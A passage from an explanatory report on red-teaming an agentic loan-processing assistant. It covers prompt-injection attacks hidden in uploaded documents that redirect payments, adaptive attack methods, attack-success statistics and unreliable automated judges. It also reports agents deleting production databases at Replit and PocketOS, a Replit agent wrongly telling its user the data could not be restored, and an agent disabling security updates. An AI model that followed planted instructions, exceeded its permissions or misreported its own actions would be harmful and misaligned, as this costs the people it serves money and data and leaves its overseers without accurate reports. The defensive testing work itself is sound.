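The lender could reasonably use all three. It would write its own list of harms first and then go through the twelve categories to see what it had missed. OWASP's guide would help it organise the work, and Microsoft's five parts would give every finding the same form. If it began with the categories, it might spend time testing for risks that don't apply to its system, such as failures in multi-agent communication when the system has only one agent.

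### Why an agent's actions matter more than its replies

Testers can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is harmful, but an agent's answer may be the least informative part of the record. The assistant could write a sound decision letter after opening five credit records unrelated to the application. It could also report that it has released the funds without ever calling the payment system, which would mislead the applicant even though no money had moved.

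Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that testers should therefore judge the whole sequence of steps, which they call a trajectory. They write it as

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t, such as the text of a document, and a_t is what it then does. An action includes the tool that the agent calls and the details that it passes on, such as an account number and an amount.

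In Zhu and Yang's example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill. Normally the agent retrieves the bill, extracts the details, verifies the account, starts the transfer and confirms the payment. Instructions hidden in the bill can add steps that gradually redirect the agent towards the attacker's account. Zhu and Yang write down the sequence of tool calls the attacker needs and measure how far each attack moves the agent along it. An attack still counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal, but the measurement also shows how close a failed attack came, which a test that records only success or failure would miss.

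Suppose a fraudulent applicant needs the lender's assistant to replace the payout account, approve the loan and release the money. In one test, the assistant ignores the planted text. In another, it changes the account and approves the loan, and the payment fails only because the test payment service has reached its daily limit. Both attacks failed, so the attack success rate is zero, even though the second completed two of the three steps. The lender would want to know about the second result before raising that limit.

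The details of each step matter as much as the order. The assistant also approves loans and releases money for honest applicants, and an attack might use the same sequence of tools. The difference is in the account number or in whether the lending policy allowed the approval.

Some experimental evidence supports paying attention to these intermediate steps. Zhu and Yang used an attack's progress through such steps to improve the next attempt, and tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as banking and workplace messaging. On the messaging tasks, their attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automatic method. These results come from a simulation in which the attackers knew in advance which steps would lead to the harm. Zhu and Yang consider this assumption reasonable, since anyone who specifies a harmful goal normally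 has to know what actions it requires. However, it makes the method better suited to harms already in the scope than to those nobody has thought of.

They also found that a weaker agent may show low measured risk only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's steps. The lender should therefore check that the assistant can complete ordinary applications in the same test setting. If it can't, its resistance to fraud will probably disappear when the supplier delivers a better model.

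The scope should therefore give the testers a complete log of tool calls, with the details of each call and the documents the assistant had read by then. OWASP's guide includes a test of whether an organisation can trace an agent's actions back to the inputs that caused them, and "untraceability" is one of the twelve categories in the Cloud Security Alliance's guide. If the lender can't produce such a log in a test, it won't have one after a real fraud either, and the testers should report the missing log as a finding.

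### A scope for the lender

The table below applies these elements to five harms that the new capability could cause. The severity levels are the three defined above.

| Harm | Attacker | Entry point | Component | Success criterion | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payment | Applicant who doesn't intend to repay | Uploaded bank statement | Model and payment tool | The test payment service receives an order for a loan that the assistant declines when the planted text is absent | Critical |
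| Unfair refusals | None | Ordinary application | Model and the lending policy in the system prompt | The assistant refuses the same applications at least 3 percentage points more often under one set of names than under another | Critical |
| Leaked credit record | Dishonest broker who prepares applicants' documents and receives copies of their letters | Uploaded payslip | Database permissions and letter tool | Any detail from another invented applicant's record appears in a letter | High |
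| Loosened lending policy | Employee with access to the assistant's settings | Page where staff edit the system prompt | System prompt and the approval process for changes | A change takes effect without a second person's approval | Critical |
| Stalled applications | Outsider | Public upload page | Processing queue and the budget for model use | Ordinary applications wait longer than one working day | Moderate |

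The severity ratings are based on the lender's average loan of €8,000 and its weekly payment checks. A trick that works for one applicant will work for his friends, and seven such loans in a week would bring the loss above €50,000.

Unfair refusals are critical because of how many people they affect. Suppose 500 people a week apply from the group the assistant treats worse. A gap of 3 percentage points then means 15 wrongful refusals a week, and the total passes 100 in the seventh week. The lender reviews its refusal rates only once a quarter, so nobody would have noticed by then. The lender's lawyers, as well as its testers, need to judge whether 3 points is the right threshold, and a smaller gap isn't automatically acceptable.

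For that row, which may look more like a benchmark than an attack, the red team finds out which ordinary details change a decision, such as a name, an address or the language of a payslip. The lender can then measure each detail's effect on a large set of applications and keep the measurement as a routine check.

The third row of the table needs a second, weaker criterion. If the assistant opens another applicant's record but puts nothing from it in the letter, the attack has failed, but the assistant has taken the first step towards a leak. The testers should record this as a near miss and say what prevented the leak. They should do the same if the assistant prepares a payment order but doesn't send it.

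### Choosing three harms out of five

Ten days won't be enough to test all five harms properly, so suppose the lender has time for three. If it chose by severity alone, it would test the three critical harms and leave out the leaked credit record. This would probably be a mistake, because severity doesn't measure how many people could cause the harm or whether the lender could undo it.

The lender can score each harm from 1 to 3 on severity, exposure and irreversibility. Exposure means how many people could trigger the harm and how often they could do so.

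| Harm | Severity | Exposure | Irreversibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Unfair refusals | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Leaked credit record | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Loosened lending policy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Stalled applications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Any applicant can attempt the first attack, and the money may be gone within an hour. Any application could be refused unfairly. The lender can reopen the case, but by then the applicant may have lost a flat or borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate, so the harm is only partly reversible. Fewer people could arrange the leak, but the lender could not recall a letter once it was sent. Only six employees can edit the lending policy. The lender could restore the old policy in a minute, but it could not recover every loan it had paid out in the meantime. Stalled applications are a nuisance, but processing resumes when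 the flood of uploads stops.

So the lender should test wrongful payments, unfair refusals and leaked records. The scores are rough judgements and multiplying them is an arbitrary choice, but adding them gives 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, which is the same order. Third place is less certain, however. If forty contractors could edit the lending policy too, its exposure would rise to 2 and it would tie with the leaked record at 12. The lender would then have to choose which of the two to leave untested, at the risk of first hearing about that failure from a customer.

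It can also deal with the remaining harms with less effort. In an hour, and without a red team, an administrator can read the list of people who may edit the system prompt and check whether changes need a second approval. An ordinary load test will show how the system copes with a flood of uploads. These checks aren't as good as an attack by a determined tester, but they are much better than nothing. The scope should state that the red team didn't test these two harms and who accepted this. Otherwise someone reading the report later will assume that it covered them.

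### What the owner leaves out

One objection to this approach is that the lender chooses what gets tested. The testers will look for the five harms the lender thought of and will probably miss a sixth. The lender may also have left out harms it preferred not to mention.

The table above has a gap of this kind, since none of its rows covers a loan that the lending policy permits but the borrower can't afford. Such a harm can easily stay off the list without anyone deciding to hide it, because the assistant would be working as the lender intended, no attacker would be involved, and the lender would earn interest for as long as the borrower kept paying.

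Majumdar and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that red teams should start before anyone builds the system and should challenge the plan behind it, which a search for flaws in a finished model takes for granted. For example, the lender's testers can show that the assistant pays the wrong people, but nobody has asked them whether it should make payments at all.

One answer is for the lender to keep two of the ten days free of any listed harm and let the testers follow up whatever looks odd, under the same rules of engagement. CAISI combined software flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that would have been hard to list in advance. Open time adds little to the cost of the exercise, and testers tend to like it. But the owner still sets the system's boundary, so open time helps only with surprises inside it. It also won't do much to expose the unaffordable loans,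 because a tester looking for odd behaviour will see the assistant applying the policy correctly.

A better way to catch that kind of omission is to have an outsider review the scope before testing starts. OWASP recommends consulting ordinary users, subject experts and representatives of the people the system affects. A debt adviser would probably have asked about unaffordable loans. The reviewer should see the list of exclusions as well as the list of harms, because an owner who wanted to avoid an inconvenient test would exclude it there. But reviewers know only what the owner shows them, and those the owner pays may soften their criticism in the hope of being hired again.

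The most ambitious scope covers the organisation as well as the system. Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages and propose questions for each. At the start, they would ask whether the problem needs AI and what motivates the people behind the project. Later, they would examine the data sources, the monitoring and what happens to stored records when the system is retired. They also note that procedures for ordinary IT incidents may not suit AI failures, because it can take an expert to tell whether an attack, a fault or a change in the data caused the failure.

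The lender could try a small version of this. On a Friday evening, the testers could raise a simulated alarm that the assistant is paying fraudulent loans, and time how long it takes for someone with the authority to stop payments. If nobody stops them until Monday morning, the lender has found a weakness that prompt injection tests would not have revealed. The testers could also ask how the company calculates its managers' bonuses, because a manager whose bonus depends on the speed of approvals has a reason to switch off any safeguard that slows approvals down.

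The case for such broad exercises rests on argument and on experience in other fields. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a trial in which a broad scope found more than a narrow one for the same money. They acknowledge that their proposal takes a lot of coordination, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI, and that much of the necessary tooling doesn't exist yet. Splitting ten days across seven stages also leaves less than a day and a half for each, and the wrongful payment alone could take three days. Whether the lender needs AI at all is better discussed before anyone builds the system than in a test a month before launch.

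None of these answers fully deals with an owner who doesn't want to know about the system's flaws. Open time and outside review work well against a lack of imagination, but an unwilling owner can cut the open time and ignore the review. Taking some decisions away from the owner helps more. At the lender, the risk committee could approve the scope and sign off on each exclusion, and the testers could send their report to the committee and the head of lending at the same time. The head of lending could still underfund the exercise, but the committee would see it.

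## Who should attack, and how many attempts are enough?

The lender now has eight days to test three harms and two more to look into anything odd. If the testers report that they couldn't make the assistant pay out a bad loan, how much the lender can rely on that result depends on who tried, what they could see, how often they tried and how they decided whether an attempt had worked.

### What each kind of tester finds

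| Tester | At the lender | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Two engineers who maintain the assistant | Forgotten accounts and old permissions that outsiders don't know about | Flaws in assumptions they share with the people who built it |
| Outside firm | Two security testers hired for ten days | Mistakes the firm has seen at other clients | Attacks that depend on how this lender does business |
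| Subject experts | A fraud investigator and a debt adviser | Applications that a real fraudster would send, and letters that would harm a borrower | Software faults |
| Affected users | Volunteers who apply under invented names, and loan officers | Unfair refusals, confusing letters, payslips the assistant can't read | Deliberate attacks |
| Automated attacker | A program in which one language model writes attacks on another | Rare failures and small variations on a known attack | Harms that nobody has described to it |

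The table is based on judgement rather than measurement, and a good tester will find problems outside their own category. It suggests that adding a second kind of tester usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. A security tester may get a forged payslip past the assistant, but the fraud investigator would know whether criminals use such forgeries and what they do when a lender asks for a second document. The volunteers need no special skill. One of them only has to upload Polish payslips and report honestly what happens.

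Automated attackers have improved fastest. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, runs them and writes up the results. They say this turns weeks of work into hours, though they work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent. The time saved is mostly time that testers spend assembling attack software, and somebody still has to decide what is worth attacking. Their demonstration reached a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, but the aim was to get harmful text out of a model on its own. It doesn't show whether an attack could get money out of an account, which is what the lender wants to know.

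A company that hires an outside firm may also be unable to tell whether the firm knows how to test AI. To help with this, CREST, a membership body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard called Security Testing of AI in August 2026, with requirements it can assess firms against, as Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, the standard covers the whole AI system, including the documents the system retrieves, its memory, its tools and the other software that acts on its output. A firm that only knows how to jailbreak chatbots should therefore struggle to qualify.

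Buyers can easily confuse this August standard with the one CREST introduced in July. The July standard, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing (CREST, 2026), covers firms that use AI in their own testing work, while the August standard, according to IoT Insider, covers their ability to test a client's AI. A firm that uses AI very well in its own work may still be hopeless at testing a client's. The August accreditation is too new for anyone to know whether accredited firms find more than others. It also applies to the firm, not to individual testers, so the lender should still ask who will do the testing and what they have tested before.

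### How instructions change the result

Even well-chosen testers will look for the problems their instructions direct them to. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined every harm in detail, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

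They then tested how much this matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one to name three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had worked.

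| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples of harm | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

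Some of these results are firmer than others. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so those comparisons are experiments. But the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so anything else that distinguished those five could explain the difference. No human testers took part. One explanation the researchers offer is that a definition of harm might make an AI attacker more inclined to refuse the job, and there's little reason to expect a fraud investigator to react the same way.

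So the lender should keep the definitions in its scope, because without them nobody could say what counts as a success. It could give one pair of testers the precise criterion for a wrongful payment, tell the other pair only to make the assistant lose money, and see whether they find different attacks. It should also attach both sets of instructions to the report. Feffer and colleagues say that nobody can interpret a success rate without those instructions. That seems right for a success rate, and for a report with no findings, but a working attack on the payment system is a finding whatever the tester was told.

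### Access, and safeguards on or off

Testers also need to know how much of the system they may see. In an open-box test, they can examine the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and calculate which input changes will alter the output. In a closed-box test, they can only send inputs and read the outputs. The lender rents its model, so it can't give testers the weights. It can give them the system prompt, the upload page's source code and the logs of every tool call, which are probably more useful for its purposes.

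With only ten days, the lender should give its testers plenty of access at first, then have someone who has seen none of the internal material try to repeat each successful attack through the public website. If the attack fails there, the lender should still fix the flaw, because an outsider could learn the internal material from a leaked system prompt or a former employee, but the fix may be less urgent.

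Testers also have to choose whether to leave safeguards on. Suppose the lender puts a filter in front of the assistant to reject documents that contain instructions. Testing with the filter on measures what an attacker can do to the product today. Turning it off lets testers measure how the model behaves when something gets through, which will matter if an attacker gets round the filter or an engineer disables it by mistake. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested four versions of Google's Gemini with the protections outside the model switched off. Their results are therefore evidence about Gemini, but not about how often the same attacks would succeed against a Google product.

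The lender has to test the filter and the model together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can understate the risk. If the filter misses one attack in twenty and the model follows one in five, multiplying gives a combined rate of 1%. That figure is correct only if the attacks that pass the filter are no more likely than average to work on the model, and an attacker will look for wording that gets past both. The EchoLeak email got past three safeguards in a row.

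A filter's ability to recognise attacks doesn't show that the agent behind it will resist them, even when the same model does both jobs. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 models both as detectors of injected instructions on web pages and as agents working on those pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

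Less obvious safeguards can also limit repeated attempts. A bank that blocks an applicant after three suspicious uploads makes it much harder for an attacker to try a hundred times. If the bank exempts its testers from the block, as OpenAI exempted the UK AI Security Institute from account bans, they will learn more about the assistant but less about a real attacker's chance of success.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

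Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

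An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A loan fraudster can keep trying, because applying is free and each application can use a different name.

The same reasoning works backwards from a clean result. Suppose the testers make n attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

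(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean attempts, then, the true rate could still be 1%. That isn't an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero, but the test can't rule it out. To get the limit down to 0.1% the testers would need 3,000 clean attempts. Ten clean attempts, which is about what a demonstration for the board might contain, leave room for a rate of roughly 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is only accurate when n is large.)

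Repetition also helps testers tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake, a problem left over from the scope. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves a weak application in 5% of runs when nobody has tampered with it. The testers add planted text and run it 20 times. Two approvals would prove very little, because the ordinary error rate would produce two or more about 26% of the time. It would produce four or more only about 1.6% of the time, so four approvals are decent evidence that the planted text had an effect.

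But if the testers try 50 different planted texts that have no effect, there is a 55% chance that at least one will reach four approvals by luck. They should run any text that appears to work another 20 times and count only the new runs. They also need to run the untouched application often enough to confirm that its error rate is 5%.

A single run per attack is too few. National AI institutes had two models attempt each of 79 hacking tasks ten times in the cybersecurity half of a joint exercise (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other did so in 57%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts per task may be enough to compare two models across many tasks, but they are too few to find an attack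 that works once in a hundred tries.

### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. Testers often break the second assumption without noticing. Suppose they take 30 ideas and write ten versions of each. If the ten versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the testers learn about as much as they would from 30 attempts. The upper limit on the success rate is then close to 10%, even though the testers will report 300 failed attacks.

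CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how far off the simple formula can be. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated office mentioned in the previous section. Attacks aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, but the formula gives almost exactly 100% for p = 57% and k = 25. Some cases were probably easy and others nearly impossible, so repetition did almost nothing for the hard ones. If four tasks eventually succeeded every time and a fifth never did, for example, the average would be 80%.

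CAISI recommends looking at each task separately for this reason, and because the tasks differ so much in how badly they would harm a victim. One of the five was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to run a malicious program, which succeeded often and could have enabled many further attacks. The lender's severity levels serve the same purpose, as long as it reports a success rate for each harm rather than an average.

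The first assumption fails because attackers also learn. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for the model they were testing, using some of the office tasks for practice and keeping others back for the test. On the held-back tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a particular company's system. The model is now old and the percentages shouldn't be applied to its successors, but the finding that tailored attacks outperform existing ones has held up much better.

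Chen and colleagues found a gap at least as wide in 2026. Hidden instructions that a deployed browser agent had met on real websites succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when the researchers replayed them word for word. When a program revised each failed attack using feedback from the target agent, the average success rate across the agents reached 78.79%, and the rate for the most vulnerable one reached 95.41%. A company that tests its assistant only against a downloaded list of known attacks would miss the attacks that succeed after revision.

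### What thousands of attackers found

Public competitions provide the best evidence of what happens when many people repeatedly attack AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest at the time, which the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour it faced.

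Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%. The paper's own average is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's rate per attempt with another's rate per session would be misleading. The average was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. The lender's assistant reads strangers' documents all day, so it is exposed to the kind of injection with the higher success rate.

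The organisers later selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. These attacks had already worked at least once, so a beginner would need more tries, but a criminal who buys a working attack would not.

A successor competition tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer, so the success rates aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier competition. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, concludes in *Insights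 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users choose between models.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded unevenly across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Participants chose their own targets, so some scenarios may have received fewer attempts. Even so, the 0.5% average probably describes few of the scenarios well. A company whose situation resembled one of the 13 broken scenarios would be at much greater risk than the average suggests.

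Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of real-world security. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation into which they were planting text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn in which to succeed, while a patient attacker can take many. Successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no point at which further attempts stopped producing them.

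A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Five families of nearly identical attacks worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single person. This is one reason a lender might choose one excellent tester over three average ones. Attacks that had broken the most resistant model also worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. It therefore makes sense to develop attacks against a resistant model, if the lender has one to practise on.

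The competition is now a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty paying people for reporting flaws in agents set up the way companies actually run them.

Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, human red teaming in this competition was close to its limit. Fewer than 1% of human attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They therefore built an automated attacker, a group of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. It could still reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust. A more capable attacker did better against every model tested.

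This is good evidence that a model can resist last year's attacks and still be vulnerable, but weaker evidence that machines now attack better than people. The figure below 1% comes from attacks that people had developed earlier, mostly against other models, while the agents could adapt to the model they were attacking. The agents also had a different goal, which was only to trigger an irrelevant and usually harmless action, such as logging someone's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring. A model may be less wary of that than of an order to move money. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. Their test is quite close to the lender's problem, because paying out a loan looks like ordinary work.

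### When the judge is also a machine

Testers who run thousands of attempts must decide which ones succeeded, and they often use another language model to do this. Even a good model's judgments can be badly misleading when successes are rare.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 5 succeed. The automated judge flags all 5 and wrongly flags only 2% of the 995 failures, but that still adds about 20 false alarms. Only one in five of the roughly 25 flags is real. If nobody checks them, the report will give a success rate of 2.5% instead of the true 0.5%.

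This can distort a decision in either direction. The head of lending might cancel a reasonable product because of a number that is five times too high. Or an engineer might open the first four flags, find nothing wrong and stop reading.

A false-alarm rate of 2% may also be optimistic. Chen and colleagues asked leading models to detect planted instructions on web pages, and the model with the best overall score, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. Detecting an attack on a page is a different task from judging whether an attack worked, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But a judge with a 14% false-alarm rate would raise about 139 false alarms in the lender's 1,000 attempts, and only one flag in 29 would be real.

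People can check 25 flags in a morning. Missed successes are more dangerous because they are hidden among results that nobody reads, and the joint exercise by national institutes suggests they are common. In the half that Singapore led, two AI agents carried out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained planted instructions, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Two other models and human annotators judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

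Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as benign. In another case, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as a failure but some automated judges did not. One judge recorded an outright refusal despite writing that an agent had started the harmful task.

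These numbers are rough because Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and the human annotators sometimes disagreed about what was harmful, so some of the "errors" are differences of opinion. People would probably disagree less about a payment to the wrong account than about most of the tasks in the exercise. Still, a judge that disagrees with people on even 15% of cases can't reliably measure a success rate of 1%.

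The lender can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary software instead of a language model for the checks that software can do. A simple program can check the test payment service's log for wrongful payments, and another can search each letter for a different invented applicant's details. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used such programmed checks in 39 of its 41 scenarios, and in 32 of those it also used a language model to assess what the agent told the user.

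For whatever remains, such as whether a letter would mislead a frightened borrower, the lender needs a judge whose errors it has measured. It can have people label a few hundred results without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their labels with the verdicts. The sample should include plenty of known successes, since a random sample might not contain any. The judge also shouldn't have to work out things the testers already know. France's institute noticed that the joint exercise had asked its judges to classify each task as malicious or benign, which the organisers already knew, and wrote a version of the instructions without that question.

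### How many attempts the lender needs

To test for wrongful payments, the lender might first have the two hired testers, the fraud investigator and one of its own engineers spend three days looking for different attack ideas, with full access to the system prompt and logs. At night, a program writes and runs variations on each idea and uses the payment log to identify which ones worked. The testers repeat the successful ones from an ordinary applicant's account with every safeguard on. The lender spends the remaining days on unfair refusals and leaked records, for which the volunteers and the debt adviser are more useful.

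Suppose the team comes up with 40 unrelated ideas, the program tries 50 versions of each, and none of the 2,000 attempts produces a wrongful payment. If versions of the same idea tend to fail together, the cautious approach is to count only 40 attempts, and 3/40 is 7.5%. The lender expects about 500 doctored applications a year. At a 7.5% success rate, it would make about 38 wrongful payments averaging €8,000 each, or roughly €300,000 in total.

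That is an upper limit, and the real loss may be far smaller. But the lender can't lower the limit much by testing for longer. To be confident of no more than one wrongful payment a year, it would need to show that fewer than 0.2% of attacks succeed, which would take 1,500 independent attempts that all fail. No team will think of that many unrelated attacks in eight days, and the supplier would change the model before a longer test could finish.

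It is much easier to reduce what each successful attack costs. If the assistant could release at most €500 per payment without an officer's approval, the same 38 payments would cost about €19,000. One question in the scope was whether the assistant may pay out money on its own and, if so, how much. After 2,000 clean attempts, a limit of €500 is defensible, but €8,000 is still too high.

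## Why test a new capability in isolation before releasing it?

There are five reasons to test the assistant on an isolated copy before connecting it to the lender's real payment account, and some of them also apply to a system that only writes text. The head of lending could object that the ten days of isolated testing were unnecessary. If a €500 limit makes each mistake affordable, the lender might connect the assistant straight away, watch what happens and fix whatever goes wrong, much as software companies do with plenty of ordinary features.

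### The argument for isolation

Nobody knows in advance how a new capability will behave. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and disables security updates because they require a restart. Agents may also combine tools in ways their developers didn't expect, or respond differently to prompts that look identical. The lender can't tell from how its assistant recommends loans what the assistant will do when a payment fails halfway. Even in a text-only assistant, a new model version can give bad advice that the old one never gave.

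An AI agent can take actions that can't be undone. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Accounts of the damage differ. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes the company rebuilding months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that the company recovered its data two days later. Another agent erased months of work on a finished TV season, if Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is right. A text-only assistant rarely does anything irreversible by itself, because someone, such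 as a frightened borrower, has to read a harmful answer and act on it first.

A new capability can harm outsiders who haven't agreed to bear the risk. The people who arrived to collect a car and found that the rental firm had no record of them had never agreed to PocketOS's use of the agent. Likewise, volunteers could agree to try the lender's new assistant, but they couldn't consent for another applicant whose credit record ends up in the volunteers' letters. A text-only assistant can also put outsiders at risk if it advises them or writes about them.

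Testers have to provoke failures, and any bad loan they obtained on a live lending system would cost the lender money. They may also need to turn safeguards off, which the lender could hardly do while processing real applications. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly checking whether an agent can get past its own monitors, filters and approval steps. With a text-only assistant, testers can usually do all this in a private account and delete the answers.

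Finally, testers can reset an isolated environment and repeat the test. The 2,000 attempts in the previous section would be hard to compare unless each began with the same records and balances. On the live system, the first fraudulent loan would change the applicant's credit history, so the second attempt would test different conditions. For a text-only assistant without memory, starting a new conversation has nearly the same effect as a reset.

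A text-only assistant needs testing before release, but it rarely needs an isolated environment. It stops being text-only as soon as another program acts on its output, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What was missing at Replit

Replit is an online service whose AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

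Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. Replit used a single database for development and live data, so the agent could change live records whenever it was working on the app. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that development and live data shared a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That explanation deserves little weight, because the same model had just been wrong about restoring the data. The missing separation explains much better why the deletion was possible.

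Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took the same view. In a post of 20 July 2025, which NDTV reproduces, he wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had started to give apps separate development and production databases. According to SaaStr, Replit also made it easier to restore a database, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent while preventing it from changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but said that users still had no real way to enforce a freeze.

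Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Users can also test changes on a temporary copy of the live system. The separation still isn't complete, because if the agent deletes a column from the development database, that column is also deleted from the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the user has to read the warning.

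Fixing the problem for older apps took much longer than a weekend. Some copied apps still shared a database with the original, and Replit scheduled the shutdown of those databases for 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Masad's post.

The damage was modest. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin described the app as a demo, although the data was real. The Stack calls the affair a social media storm and faults him for believing the agent about the backups. That's a fair criticism, but Replit's setup would have been just as dangerous for an app with paying customers.

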